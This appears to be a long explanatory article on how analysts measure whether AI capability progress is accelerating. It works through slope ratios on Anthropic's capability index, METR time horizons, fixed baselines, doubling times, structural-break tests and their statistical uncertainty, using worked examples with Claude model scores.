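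In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up code that trains a language model, and its score is the average speedup. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 16.5, 34.0 and 51.9. Measured in points, the gains were 17.5 and 17.9, so progress per generation was steady. In doublings, the gains were 1.04 and 0.61, so progress slowed by about 40%. The task has no ceiling at 100%, so saturation doesn't explain the slowdown, and the scores don't determine which scale is right.

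The ECI and METR's time horizon also differ in scale. Equal gains on the ECI correspond to roughly equal numbers of doublings in the time horizon, so a straight line on the ECI is an exponential curve in hours. Researchers therefore usually compare doubling times to test whether the time horizon is accelerating, because any steady exponential would count as acceleration if measured in hours.

### Whether general capability has a natural scale

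Lewis argues that no scale for general capability is the correct one. Benchmarks can show which of two models is better, because a model with higher scores is probably better at the underlying skill. Measuring how much better requires a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of ability, which ordinary test scores don't provide. If one pupil gets 6 out of 10 on a school mathematics test and another gets 4, that doesn't show that the first is 50% better at mathematics.

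On Lewis's account, the ECI does not really solve this problem, because its units come from the logistic curve it uses to convert scores into capability. Going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit because of the curve's shape. Ho and colleagues tried a clipped straight line instead, which would count percentage points equally, and it fitted their data about as well. The ECI also assumes that benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. Lewis compares the index with attempts to chart children's progress by linking tests from different school years, where the choice of method can make the same children's progress seem to speed up or slow down.

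Measuring capability in hours doesn't resolve the choice of scale either. Lewis points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719. If capability rose in proportion to hours, that one update would have added more than all earlier progress in AI. Lewis suggests a logarithmic scale because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, but regards this as a matter of interpretation. For broad questions, Lewis finds economic measures the least bad, since a dollar has a clear meaning. But revenue has problems too. A reader of the post noted that if Anthropic's revenue trend continued, the company would earn as much as the rest of the world economy in about three years.

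A scale does not have to be natural to be useful, as long as it predicts something outside itself. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the ECI, but that relative changes in slope still indicate faster or slower progress. To test the link to METR's time horizon, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from their capability scores to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The line accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. One unit of capability multiplied the horizon by about 40. Given this relationship, a slope ratio of 2 on the index means that the length of task that models can handle now doubles about twice as often.

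The reply also relies on agreement among several measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures and finds a clear acceleration in several, at about the time reasoning models appeared. It also warns that performance may have improved more on tasks with easily checked answers than on others, and that few benchmarks cover enough releases for such a comparison.

Lewis thinks the agreement may come from a shared flaw. METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks, and METR's trend steepens roughly when models finish the short set. A longer task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, so it magnifies small improvements. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. The ECI's mix of benchmarks shifted towards multi-step reasoning at about the same time, so both trends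 could steepen even if the underlying rate of progress hasn't changed.

Lewis is right that a slope ratio of 2 means twice as many index points a year, and that calling it "twice as much progress" goes beyond the data. The ratio is still not arbitrary. Lewis accepts that another plausible curve would change the ECI's details but leave the broad picture much the same, and ECI scores already follow the models' rank order closely, with a correlation of about 0.97. If an analyst fixes the scale before seeing the newest scores and a previously straight trend then bends, that change needs an explanation.

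The changing mix of benchmarks is the more serious objection, because fixing the scale in advance does not remove it. Researchers can test for its effect by recalculating the ratio on the same set of benchmarks for both periods, but saturation limits that test. A benchmark that separated the models of 2023 usually does little to separate those of 2026, and the newer benchmarks were too hard for the 2023 models. Saturation also weakens the outside anchor, since METR's suite could not give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

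## How a slope ratio is calculated

Anthropic takes the best AECI score of each of its models and drops every model that did not set a new record. It then chooses one model as a breakpoint, which splits the trend into an early and a late segment. It fits a straight line to each segment and divides the late slope by the early slope. It repeats the calculation with two other breakpoints, which gives three ratios. Anthropic adapted the method from Ho and colleagues, who developed it to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress.

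### Choosing the models

Anthropic uses only the highest-scoring setting of each model. Otherwise a strong model on a low-effort setting would look like a weak model and bend the trend downwards.

This rule may slightly favour newer models. Every score contains some error, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high. Claude 3 Opus had no adjustable reasoning, while recent models have several effort levels and so have more chances of a lucky score.

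Anthropic then keeps only record models, those that score higher than every earlier model in the series. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported AECI scores of 155.5 for that model, 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos Preview. (Anthropic used 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25, which may be why Mythos Preview scored lower than the 161 on the earlier chart.) Neither Opus model scored higher than Mythos Preview, so neither was added to the trend, and the slope ratios did not change.

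The record rule is suited to measuring how fast the best available capability is rising. Developers often release a smaller, cheaper model after a large one, so a trend through all releases would mix changes in capability with changes in product range. But the rule also removes evidence that a jump was unusual, because a weaker later model can't lower the ratio.

### Choosing the breakpoint

Anthropic uses the three record models before the newest one as breakpoints. For Mythos Preview, these include Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5. Ho and colleagues instead use a program to find the breakpoint that best fits the data. In their public data, the breakpoint was April 2024, when the rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units per year, a ratio of 1.95.

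An estimated breakpoint gives a single ratio at the point where the trend bends most clearly, but that point can be long before the newest model. Anthropic's breakpoints are always close to the newest model, which is the one it has to assess, but this leaves very few models in the late segment.

### A worked example

The table lists approximate AECI scores for six Claude models. The last column shows the speed of each step, calculated from the two scores and the number of days between them.

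| Model | Release date | Days since Claude 3 Opus | AECI | Points per year since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 0 | 122 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 108 | 130 | 27.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 357 | 138 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 630 | 145 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 703 | 152 | 35.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 764 | 161 | 53.9 |

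Anterola and colleagues read five of the scores off Anthropic's chart but gave none for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table uses 130 for that model, on the assumption that Anthropic kept the anchor from the public index.

The table is also missing some record models. It has five, while a line that Anthropic later fitted to its record models up to Opus 4.6 used eight. One of the missing models is probably Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, which scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Ho and colleagues' scale (2.26 against 2.22). The example therefore shows how the method works but cannot reproduce Anthropic's result.

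A fitted line is the one with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Its slope is:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)(C_i-\bar C)}{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}$$

Here $t_i$ is a model's release date in days, $C_i$ is its score, and $\bar t$ and $\bar C$ are their averages over the segment.

If Opus 4.5 is the breakpoint and counts in both segments, the late segment contains Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Their average date is 699 days and their average score is 152.67. The dates differ from their average by −69, 4 and 65 days, and the scores differ from theirs by −7.67, −0.67 and 8.33 points. The products of these differences add up to 1,068, and the squared date differences add up to 9,002. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a slope of 0.1186 points per day, or 43.3 per year.

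The same calculation for the four models from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5 gives an early slope of 12.7 points per year. The slope ratio is 43.3/12.7, or about 3.4.

| Breakpoint | Models in early segment | Early slope (points per year) | Models in late segment | Late slope (points per year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 15.5 | 4 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 12.7 | 3 | 43.3 | 3.4 |
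| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 13.8 | 2 | 53.9 | 3.9 |

The ratio almost triples between the first two rows because Claude models gained only 7 points in the nine months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the slowest step in the table. Moving the breakpoint from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 shifts those nine months out of the late segment, where they lower the slope, and into the early segment. The late segment then contains only the two fast steps that followed.

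The ratios of 3.4 and 3.9 fall within Anthropic's published range of 1.86 to 4.3. The ratio of 1.2 falls below it, probably because Anthropic's third breakpoint was a later model that is missing from the table.

The result also depends on which segment includes the breakpoint model. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts only in the early segment, the slow step after it drops out of both segments, and the ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.8. If it counts only in the late segment, the early segment contains only the fast step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the ratio falls to 0.7. Counting the model in both segments is the most sensible choice with so few points, because every step then belongs to exactly one segment.

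The record rule affects the ratio just as much. Without it, Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, would enter the calculation with a score of about 154. The late slope from Opus 4.6 onwards would then drop from 53.9 to 26.3 points per year, and the ratio from 3.9 to 1.9.

Anthropic also ran a walk-forward analysis to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. For each earlier release date, it refitted the whole index using only the data available then. The system card describes this check but does not list the earlier ratios.

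The six scores allow a rough imitation of this calculation, although they come from a single later fit of the index. Dividing each model's rate of gain over the previous model by the slope of the line through all earlier models gives 0.4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.6 for Opus 4.5, 2.8 for Opus 4.6 and 3.9 for Mythos Preview. On these approximate scores, Opus 4.6 would already have looked like a sharp break when it came out.

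### Joined lines and separate lines

The example fits the two lines separately, so they don't have to meet at the breakpoint. With Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, the early line reaches 150.3 on that model's release date, while the late line starts at the model's actual score of 152. Neither slope includes the progress of about 1.7 points between them.

An analyst can instead require the two lines to meet:

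$$C(t) = a + b\,t + d\,\max(0,\,t-k)$$

The breakpoint date is $k$. The early slope is $b$, the late slope is $b+d$, and the slope ratio is $1+d/b$. A single fit to all the models determines $a$, $b$ and $d$, so a model released after the breakpoint can also change the early slope.

The table compares the two methods on the six models. Slopes are in points per year.

| Breakpoint | Separate lines: slopes | Separate lines: ratio | Joined lines: slopes | Joined lines: ratio |
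|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.5 and 18.2 | 1.2 | 13.5 and 17.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.7 and 43.3 | 3.4 | 12.3 and 39.8 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.8 and 53.9 | 3.9 | 13.8 and 63.7 | 4.6 |

The largest difference is in the last row. The joined late line rises from 150.3 to 161 in 61 days, a gain of 10.7 points instead of 9, so its slope is steeper.

If a program also chooses the breakpoint date for the joined lines, as in Ho and colleagues' method, the best fit bends in early January 2026 and has a ratio of 4.2. No model in the table came out then, but the program chooses the date that lets two joined lines pass closest to all six scores, which need not be a release date.

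Anthropic describes its method only as a "simple two-piece linear fit", but the published slopes suggest that it made the two lines meet at the breakpoint. According to the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, the chart's legend gives a late slope of 67.4 points per year for the breakpoint at Opus 4.6. That slope implies a gain of 11.3 points over the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and the later model, but their scores on the chart are only 8 or 9 points apart. The newsletter notes the mismatch and suggests that it may have misread the chart. A late line that starts below Opus 4.6's score, where it meets the early line, would explain the mismatch without any misreading.

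The late slope of 28.8 points per year that the legend gives for the breakpoint at Opus 4.5 also fits this explanation. A separate line through the last three models would rise by about 43 points per year. A line joined to the early one could be that much flatter if the missing record models raised the early line above Opus 4.5's score.

The methods also differ in how they treat a level shift, which is a one-off jump above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. Suppose a company releases a model every six months and the scores are 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 30 and 35. Scores rise by 5 points per release, except for an extra 5-point jump after the fourth model. If the fourth model counts only in the early segment, separate lines give a ratio of 1, and the jump appears as a gap between them. If it counts in both segments, separate lines give a ratio of 1.3. Joined lines give 1.2.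 In the last two cases, the ratio is above 1 because part of the jump is counted as a faster rate of progress.

Fitting completely separate lines would be the best way to tell a jump from an acceleration, but it requires at least two models after the jump, and there was only one when Mythos Preview came out.

### Dividing by a fixed baseline

The early segment of Anthropic's ratio moves forward as new models come out. Anterola and colleagues instead divide the latest rate of gain by a baseline that stays the same. They define the latest rate as:

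$$r_{n,k} = \frac{C_n - C_{n-k}}{t_n - t_{n-k}}$$

Here $n$ is the newest record model, and $k$ is the number of record models to go back. The measure is $r_{n,k}/r_0$, where $r_0$ is the rate in a reference period agreed on in advance. This ratio is how many times as fast progress is now as in that period.

They also require the recent period to last at least three months, so that two releases in quick succession cannot produce a very high rate. Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so they go back to Opus 4.5:

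$$r_{n,2} = \frac{161-145}{134}\times 365 = 43.6 \qquad r_0 = \frac{138-122}{357}\times 365 = 16.4$$

The baseline rate, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is 16.4 points per year. Dividing the recent rate of 43.6 by this baseline gives a slope ratio of 2.66. Measuring the recent rate from Opus 4.6, which ignores the three-month rule, raises it to 53.9 and the ratio to 3.29. Both ratios are below the factor of five that Anterola and colleagues propose as a common safety threshold.

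The gain is 16 points in both the baseline and the recent period, so the first ratio is 357 days divided by 134.

The ratio depends on the reference period. If the baseline ended at Opus 4.5 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its slope would be 13.3 points per year, and the ratio would rise from 2.66 to 3.3. Anterola and colleagues mention two candidate periods, 2018 to 2024 (used in Anthropic's earlier policies) and 2024 alone (used in OpenAI's policy). A longer period allows a more precise estimate, but if progress had already sped up by 2024, a baseline from that year alone would be higher and make later acceleration look smaller. They also consider using the best models across the industry instead of a single company's.

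A fixed baseline matters most if progress keeps speeding up. Suppose the rate of gain starts at 10 points per year and grows by 50% every year. The table shows each year's rate divided by each of three baselines.

| Year | Points per year | Divided by the previous year | Divided by the average of all earlier years | Divided by year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | |
| 2 | 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
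| 3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 50.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

A company that compared each year with the one before would report the same modest acceleration every time, even though progress in year 5 is five times as fast as in year 1. Anthropic's ratio is closer to the column that uses all earlier years, since its early segment goes back to the start of the series. That ratio rises, but only half as high as the ratio to year 1. Anterola and colleagues warn that with a moving baseline, analysts might never see a break in the trend, however much faster progress became.

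A moving baseline is better for checking whether progress is still speeding up. If progress triples its speed once and then stays steady, a fixed-baseline ratio stays at 3, but a slope ratio, whose baseline moves, falls back to 1 once all of its segments lie after the change. The fixed baseline suits a limit on speed, because safety tests and defences have to keep up with a fast rate even when it has stopped rising.

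On an index like the AECI, "fixed" has to mean that the reference period stays the same, not the number 16.4. After every refit, an analyst needs to recalculate $r_0$ from the new scores of the same older models.

### Distance above the old trend

A third method uses no late slope at all. The analyst fits a line to the models before the newest one, extends it to the newest release date, and measures how far the new model lies above it. Dividing that distance by the line's slope converts it to time:

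$$\text{months ahead} = 12 \times \frac{C_n - \hat C_n}{b}$$

Here $\hat C_n$ is the score the old line predicts for the new model's release date, and $b$ is the line's slope in points per year. The result is how much earlier the model arrived than the old trend implied.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it fitted such a line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found a slope of 13.6 points per year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about 5 months ahead, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or a little less than a month ahead. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi uses the contrast between the two models as a rough measure of how much Mythos Preview gained over the old trend.

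A line fitted to the five earlier models in the worked example has almost the same slope, 13.8 points per year, but Mythos Preview is 8.4 points above it, or about 7 months ahead. The missing record models probably account for much of the difference, since including them could raise the whole line without making it steeper. Anthropic may also have revised its scores between the two system cards.

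Measuring a model's lead in months makes it possible to compare indexes with different units. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and finds that Mythos Preview is around 7 months ahead of trend. Those months are based on the earlier pace of progress in cybersecurity, which may differ from the pace of general capability.

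Some commentators use a similar measure, the number of months of normal progress in a single step. Todd's newsletter describes Mythos Preview as about 6 months of progress in 2.2 months, which is a ratio of 2.7. In the worked example, the step from Opus 4.6 is worth 7.8 months at the old rate and took 2.0 months, a gain of 5.8 months against the trend. Opus 4.6 was already 1.4 months ahead of the line, so the new model is about 7 months above trend. A step's size in months and a model's distance above trend can therefore differ by several months, even when they come from the same scores.

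The exact release date affects distance above trend less than it affects the slope ratio. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two weeks later, the distance in the worked example would have been 7.8 points instead of 8.4, or about 6% lower. The slope ratio with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6 would have been 3.2 instead of 3.9, or about 19% lower, because it divides the gain by a gap of only two months.

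However, a single new model's distance from the old line is not enough to distinguish a one-off jump from a faster rate. If the next record models are also about 5 months ahead of the line, Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. If they are 10 and then 15 months ahead, the rate has risen.

### Ratios of doubling times

All the methods so far assume that steady progress follows a straight line. For METR's time horizon, which grows exponentially, researchers compare doubling times instead. If two measurements $H_1$ and $H_2$ lie $\Delta t$ apart, the doubling time is:

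$$T = \Delta t\,\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(H_2/H_1)}$$

From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose from 293 to 719 minutes. That is about 1.3 doublings in 73 days, or a doubling time of about 56 days. With more models, the analyst fits a line to the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon. The slope of that line is the number of doublings per year, and dividing 1 by it gives the doubling time in years.

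When progress is measured in doubling times, the slope ratio is the earlier doubling time divided by the later one, because a shorter doubling time means faster progress. Ho and colleagues apply this to METR's finding that the doubling time shortened from about 7 months to about 4 in 2024. Dividing 7 by 4 gives 1.75, so doublings came about 1.75 times as often.

This is an ordinary slope ratio on a logarithmic scale. When a score grows exponentially, Anterola and colleagues adjust their fixed-baseline measure in the same way, replacing the difference between two scores with the logarithm of their ratio.

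If an index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, the ratio of the late slope to the early slope should equal the ratio of the early doubling time to the late one. Ho and colleagues' time horizon grows by a factor of about 40 per unit of capability, so their early slope of 0.352 units per year corresponds to a doubling time of 6.4 months, and their late slope of 0.689 corresponds to 3.3 months. Dividing 6.4 by 3.3 gives about 1.95, as does dividing 0.689 by 0.352.

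Forecasting AI Futures uses this relationship in reverse to predict time horizons from the AECI. It divides a doubling time of about three months since 2024 by the two ends of Anthropic's range, which gives about 1.6 and 0.7 months. The prediction depends on the time horizon continuing to rise in step with the index. It also applies a ratio for Anthropic's models alone to an industry-wide doubling time, and the industry's trend had already sped up in 2024.

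## What a few model generations can and cannot show

The highest ratio in the last section's worked example, 3.9, uses a late segment of only two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. A straight line fits any two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether either score is wrong.

### What one point or one month changes

The two models came out 61 days apart, about a sixth of a year, so converting the gain into points per year multiplies both the gain and any error in it by six. An error of one index point changes the late slope by 6 points per year and the ratio by about 0.4. An error in Opus 4.6's score changes the ratio slightly more, because that model is the breakpoint and its score affects both slopes.

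The table starts from the worked example and changes one thing at a time, then all of them together.

| Change | Late slope (points per year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 3.9 |
| Mythos Preview scores 160 instead of 161 | 47.9 | 3.5 |
| Opus 4.6 scores 153 instead of 152 | 47.9 | 3.4 |
| Mythos Preview comes out 30 days later | 36.1 | 2.6 |
| All three | 28.1 | 2.0 |

All of these changes are plausible. On the public index, the 90% interval for o1 extends from 1.8 points below its score to 1.0 above, and Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's error bars as "quite large". The reading of 153 for Opus 4.6 comes from a newsletter, Forecasting AI Futures. Staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview 42 days before the announcement, so its date could well have fallen in a different month.

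The same three changes in the opposite direction would raise the ratio to 9.6. Errors of this size can thus halve the ratio or more than double it.

### How precisely a short segment fixes a slope

Models rarely land exactly on a trend line. Their scores contain errors, and some models really are a little better or worse than the trend. The typical distance from the line is the scatter, σ. If n models come out at even intervals of h years, the standard error of the fitted slope, which is the typical size of its error, is:

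$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{h}\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}$$

Suppose a developer sets a new record every quarter, and the records scatter around the trend line by 2 points, close to the roughly 2.4 points for the first five Claude models in the worked example. Progress then doubles from 14 to 28 points per year. The table shows how well the late segment reveals that doubling. Its last column assumes eight quarterly records before the change, a known scatter, and a test that raises a false alarm on 5% of steady trends.

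| Models in the late segment | Standard error (points per year) | Chance of detecting the doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3 | 23% |
| 3 | 5.7 | 68% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 96% |

With two models, the standard error is almost as large as the 14-point change, so the test misses the doubling about three times out of four. Each additional model helps a great deal, because it adds a data point and lengthens the period.

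A longer period lowers the standard error more than extra models do. Releasing six models instead of three quarterly ones over the same half-year would lower the standard error only from 5.7 to 4.8. Two more quarterly releases would extend the period to a year and lower the standard error to 2.5. A company therefore cannot prove an acceleration much sooner by releasing models more often.

The table is optimistic in treating the scatter as known. An analyst can't estimate the scatter from two late-segment models alone, because the line fits them perfectly. With four models, the estimate is so rough that the 95% margin on the slope is about 15 points per year, more than the change itself. Using the early segment's scatter instead solves this only if new models stray from the trend about as much as old ones did.

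### Why the interval around a ratio is lopsided

The early slope is uncertain too. Because the ratio divides by this slope, an error in it can raise the ratio more than lower it. Suppose the late slope is exactly 28 and the early slope is 14, give or take 4. The ratio is 2, but it rises to 2.8 if the early slope is 10 and falls only to 1.6 if the early slope is 18.

The statistician E. C. Fieller published a method in 1954 that takes this into account. The analyst goes through the possible ratios and checks for each one whether the late slope, minus that ratio times the early slope, is close enough to zero to be chance. The interval contains every ratio ρ that passes:

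$$(b_2-\rho\,b_1)^2 \le z^2\,(s_2^2+\rho^2 s_1^2)$$

The early and late slopes are $b_1$ and $b_2$, their standard errors are $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This form assumes that the two segments share no models. For slopes of 14 and 28, with quarterly records and 2 points of scatter as before, the method gives these intervals around a ratio of 2:

| Models in each segment | 95% interval for the ratio |
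|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| 4 | 1.2 to 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 to 9.8 |
| 2 | No upper limit |

The interval in the last row has no upper limit because two models are too few to establish that the early slope was above zero, and a ratio grows without bound as its denominator approaches zero. Biologists have long had the same problem with slope-ratio assays, which compare the strength of two preparations by dividing the slopes of their dose-response lines. Ghosh and colleagues class this assay with Fieller's problem and point out that Fieller's method can produce an interval covering the entire number line.

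A common shortcut is to treat the early slope as exact, which can make the interval too narrow. With four models in each segment, the shortcut gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.5 instead of 1.2 to 4.1. Simulations in *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits, show that intervals from shortcuts of this kind can contain the true ratio much less often than their stated confidence level.

The early slope in the worked example is fairly precise, at 13.8 points per year with a standard error of 1.4. Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the late slope of 53.9, whose standard error is about 21 if Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scatter as much as the earlier models. Fieller's method, adjusted because both segments contain Opus 4.6, gives an interval of 0.9 to 7.7 around the ratio of 3.9. The interval widens to between −0.7 and 10.9 if we allow for the scatter being estimated from only five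 models. These figures rest on approximate scores, but both intervals include 1, so neither rules out steady progress.

### Testing for a break at an unknown date

An analyst can also test for a change directly, without forming a ratio. In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow proposed comparing two fits, one with a single line through all the data and one with a separate line on each side of a chosen date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

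$$F = \frac{(S_1-S_2)/2}{S_2/(N-4)}$$

$S_1$ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, $S_2$ is the sum around the two lines, and $N$ is the number of models. We divide by 2 because a second line needs two more values, a slope and an intercept, and $N-4$ is the number of models minus the four values that define the two lines.

Splitting the six Claude scores into two groups of three gives slopes of 15.5 and 43.3 points per year, a ratio of 2.8. The sum of squared errors falls from 60.6 with one line to 8.3 with two, so F is 6.3. Fitting two lines uses four parameters, which leaves only two degrees of freedom, so a steady trend would produce an F at least that large about 14% of the time. This is the p-value, and researchers conventionally want it below 5% before they call a break significant.

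The p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the scores. People usually suspect a break because they have noticed a bend in the scores, and they place the date at the bend. Ball, in *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?*, warns that a date chosen this way can make the test indicate a break where none exists. Trying several dates also makes a false alarm more likely. Three independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would produce at least one false alarm about 14% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so their combined rate is below 14% but still above 5%.

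Anthropic published the full range of ratios from its three breakpoints, which is better than reporting only the highest one. However, the range doesn't show the false-alarm rate, which is how often a steady trend would produce a similar range.

The standard correction is to compute F at every eligible date and compare the largest value with a higher threshold. For a long series scanned across the middle 70% of its dates, the 5% significance threshold rises from about 3.0 to about 5.9. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, describes tests for a break of unknown timing as one of three major innovations of the previous fifteen years and applies them to American labour productivity.

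The published thresholds assume long series, which AI researchers don't have. They can use a bootstrap instead, which works out the threshold from the data at hand:

1. Fit a single line to the real scores and record how far each model lies from it.
2. Build an artificial series with no break by adding randomly drawn distances back onto the line.
3. Scan that series for its largest F, exactly as with the real data.
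4. Repeat this thousands of times and count how often the artificial series produces a larger F than the real one.

That share is the corrected p-value. Each artificial series goes through the same search, so the p-value accounts for the extra false alarms that the search creates. A small p-value does not prove that the trend changed suddenly, because gradual acceleration also produces a large F.

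### Two measures, one break

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applies this procedure to a new benchmark of research skill. A model plans machine-learning experiments and interprets the results, while a separate, fixed model writes and runs the code. Each run can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The benchmark has eight tasks, and the best attempt by a human expert sets the reference level on each.

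Jaffe and Sherburn scored each model in two ways. The compute multiplier compares how much chip time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score, so a model that needs 20 hours where the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares only the final results, on a scale where a weak baseline submission scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. They fitted trends to 17 frontier models on a logarithmic scale, scanned every release date with at least three models on each side, and built 3,000 artificial series for the bootstrap.

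| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by one line | 82% | 83% |
| Date of the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| Corrected p-value | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14.0 months before, 3.0 after | 14.6 months throughout |

For the compute multiplier, the doubling times give a slope ratio of about 4.7. The performance multiplier bends at the same date, the release of GPT-5.2, but not by enough to pass the test, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single line. Without the correction for searching for the bend's date, an F of 7.2 on 17 models would have a p-value of about 0.01, and the performance multiplier would also have seemed to accelerate.

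Both columns use the same runs, so the difference comes from how the two measures convert a run into a number. From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose about twofold, from 0.53 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose about nineteenfold, from 0.12 to 2.30. Scores on a task usually climb quickly at first and then flatten, so a model that ends slightly ahead of the expert can have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. The compute multiplier is more useful for forecasting how fast AI could speed up research, but its acceleration does not mean that the models' final results are improving faster.

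The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and searched for the break again in each sample. Only 48% of the samples placed it at GPT-5.2, and another 20% placed it at GPT-5.4, a later release. The 95% interval for the new doubling time is 2.3 to 4.8 months if the break date is held fixed, and 1.7 to 5.0 months if it can vary.

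When the analysis was repeated under a range of other choices, the break passed the 5% threshold in at least 91% of samples in every case except one. Without the two newest models, it passed in 82%, so the result depends partly on them. The evidence is stronger than for a single company's index mainly because 11 of the 17 models came out at the same time as GPT-5.2 or later. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the tasks, because there are only eight and a model's multiplier can differ between them by orders of magnitude.

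### A trial with planted accelerations

Running a method on data with a known answer shows how often it errs. Ho and colleagues did this by simulating models whose capability rose at a steady rate, based on the 0.55 units per year they had measured for real models. They then multiplied that rate by 2, 4 or 8 from a chosen date, such as the start of 2027. The simulated benchmarks kept getting harder at the original rate.

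In Ho and colleagues' example set-up, 600 models came out between 2020 and 2030, and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. They added random noise to the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties, and discarded scores near 0% or 100%. Using only the remaining scores, they estimated each model's capability and fitted a two-piece line, including its breakpoint, to the frontier models. They counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio exceeded a set threshold.

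With moderate noise and every new model on the faster trend, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of new models were on the faster trend than when all of them were. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a twofold or eightfold one.

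Ho and colleagues then ran the method on simulated data with no acceleration. It still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. These false alarms also weaken the finding that the method detects real accelerations quickly, because some will occur soon after a real change purely by luck.

Because the false-alarm rate is 38%, an alarm is only limited evidence of acceleration. Suppose progress has really accelerated in 20 of 100 periods and the method catches all 20. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so only 40% of its alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues conclude that the method is useful for flagging periods that deserve a closer look, but that researchers should confirm any acceleration with other evidence. They call the procedure ad hoc and suggest borrowing from sequential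 testing, a branch of statistics for checking data repeatedly as new results arrive.

The slope ratio in the public data was 1.95, just under the paper's threshold of 2, so by that rule the method did not detect an acceleration.

The trial was also easier than the task a single company faces. In the example set-up, about 15 new models arrive in each three-month period, and the frontier can come from any developer. The same method applied to a late segment of two or three Claude models would probably take longer to detect a real change, raise more false alarms, or both.

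### Removing data and replaying the past

Anthropic did not publish a p-value for its slope ratio, but it describes two checks, ablation and walk-forward analysis. Ablation repeats the calculation with part of the data removed, here families of benchmarks or groups of models.

Recomputing the slope ratio without one family of benchmarks can show whether an acceleration comes from one kind of test. If Mythos Preview's lead came mostly from new coding benchmarks, for example, the ratio would fall sharply without them. The check would also reveal a group of near-duplicate benchmarks that count one skill many times. It can't detect a flaw that every family shares, such as a shortage of benchmarks hard enough for the newest model.

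Removing a group of models shows whether the ratio depends on the few models that link old benchmarks to new ones. It can also show whether the baseline depends on one unusual early model. In the worked example with Opus 4.5 as the breakpoint, the ratio is 3.4, and leaving out any one of the three older models gives a value between 3.2 and 4.1.

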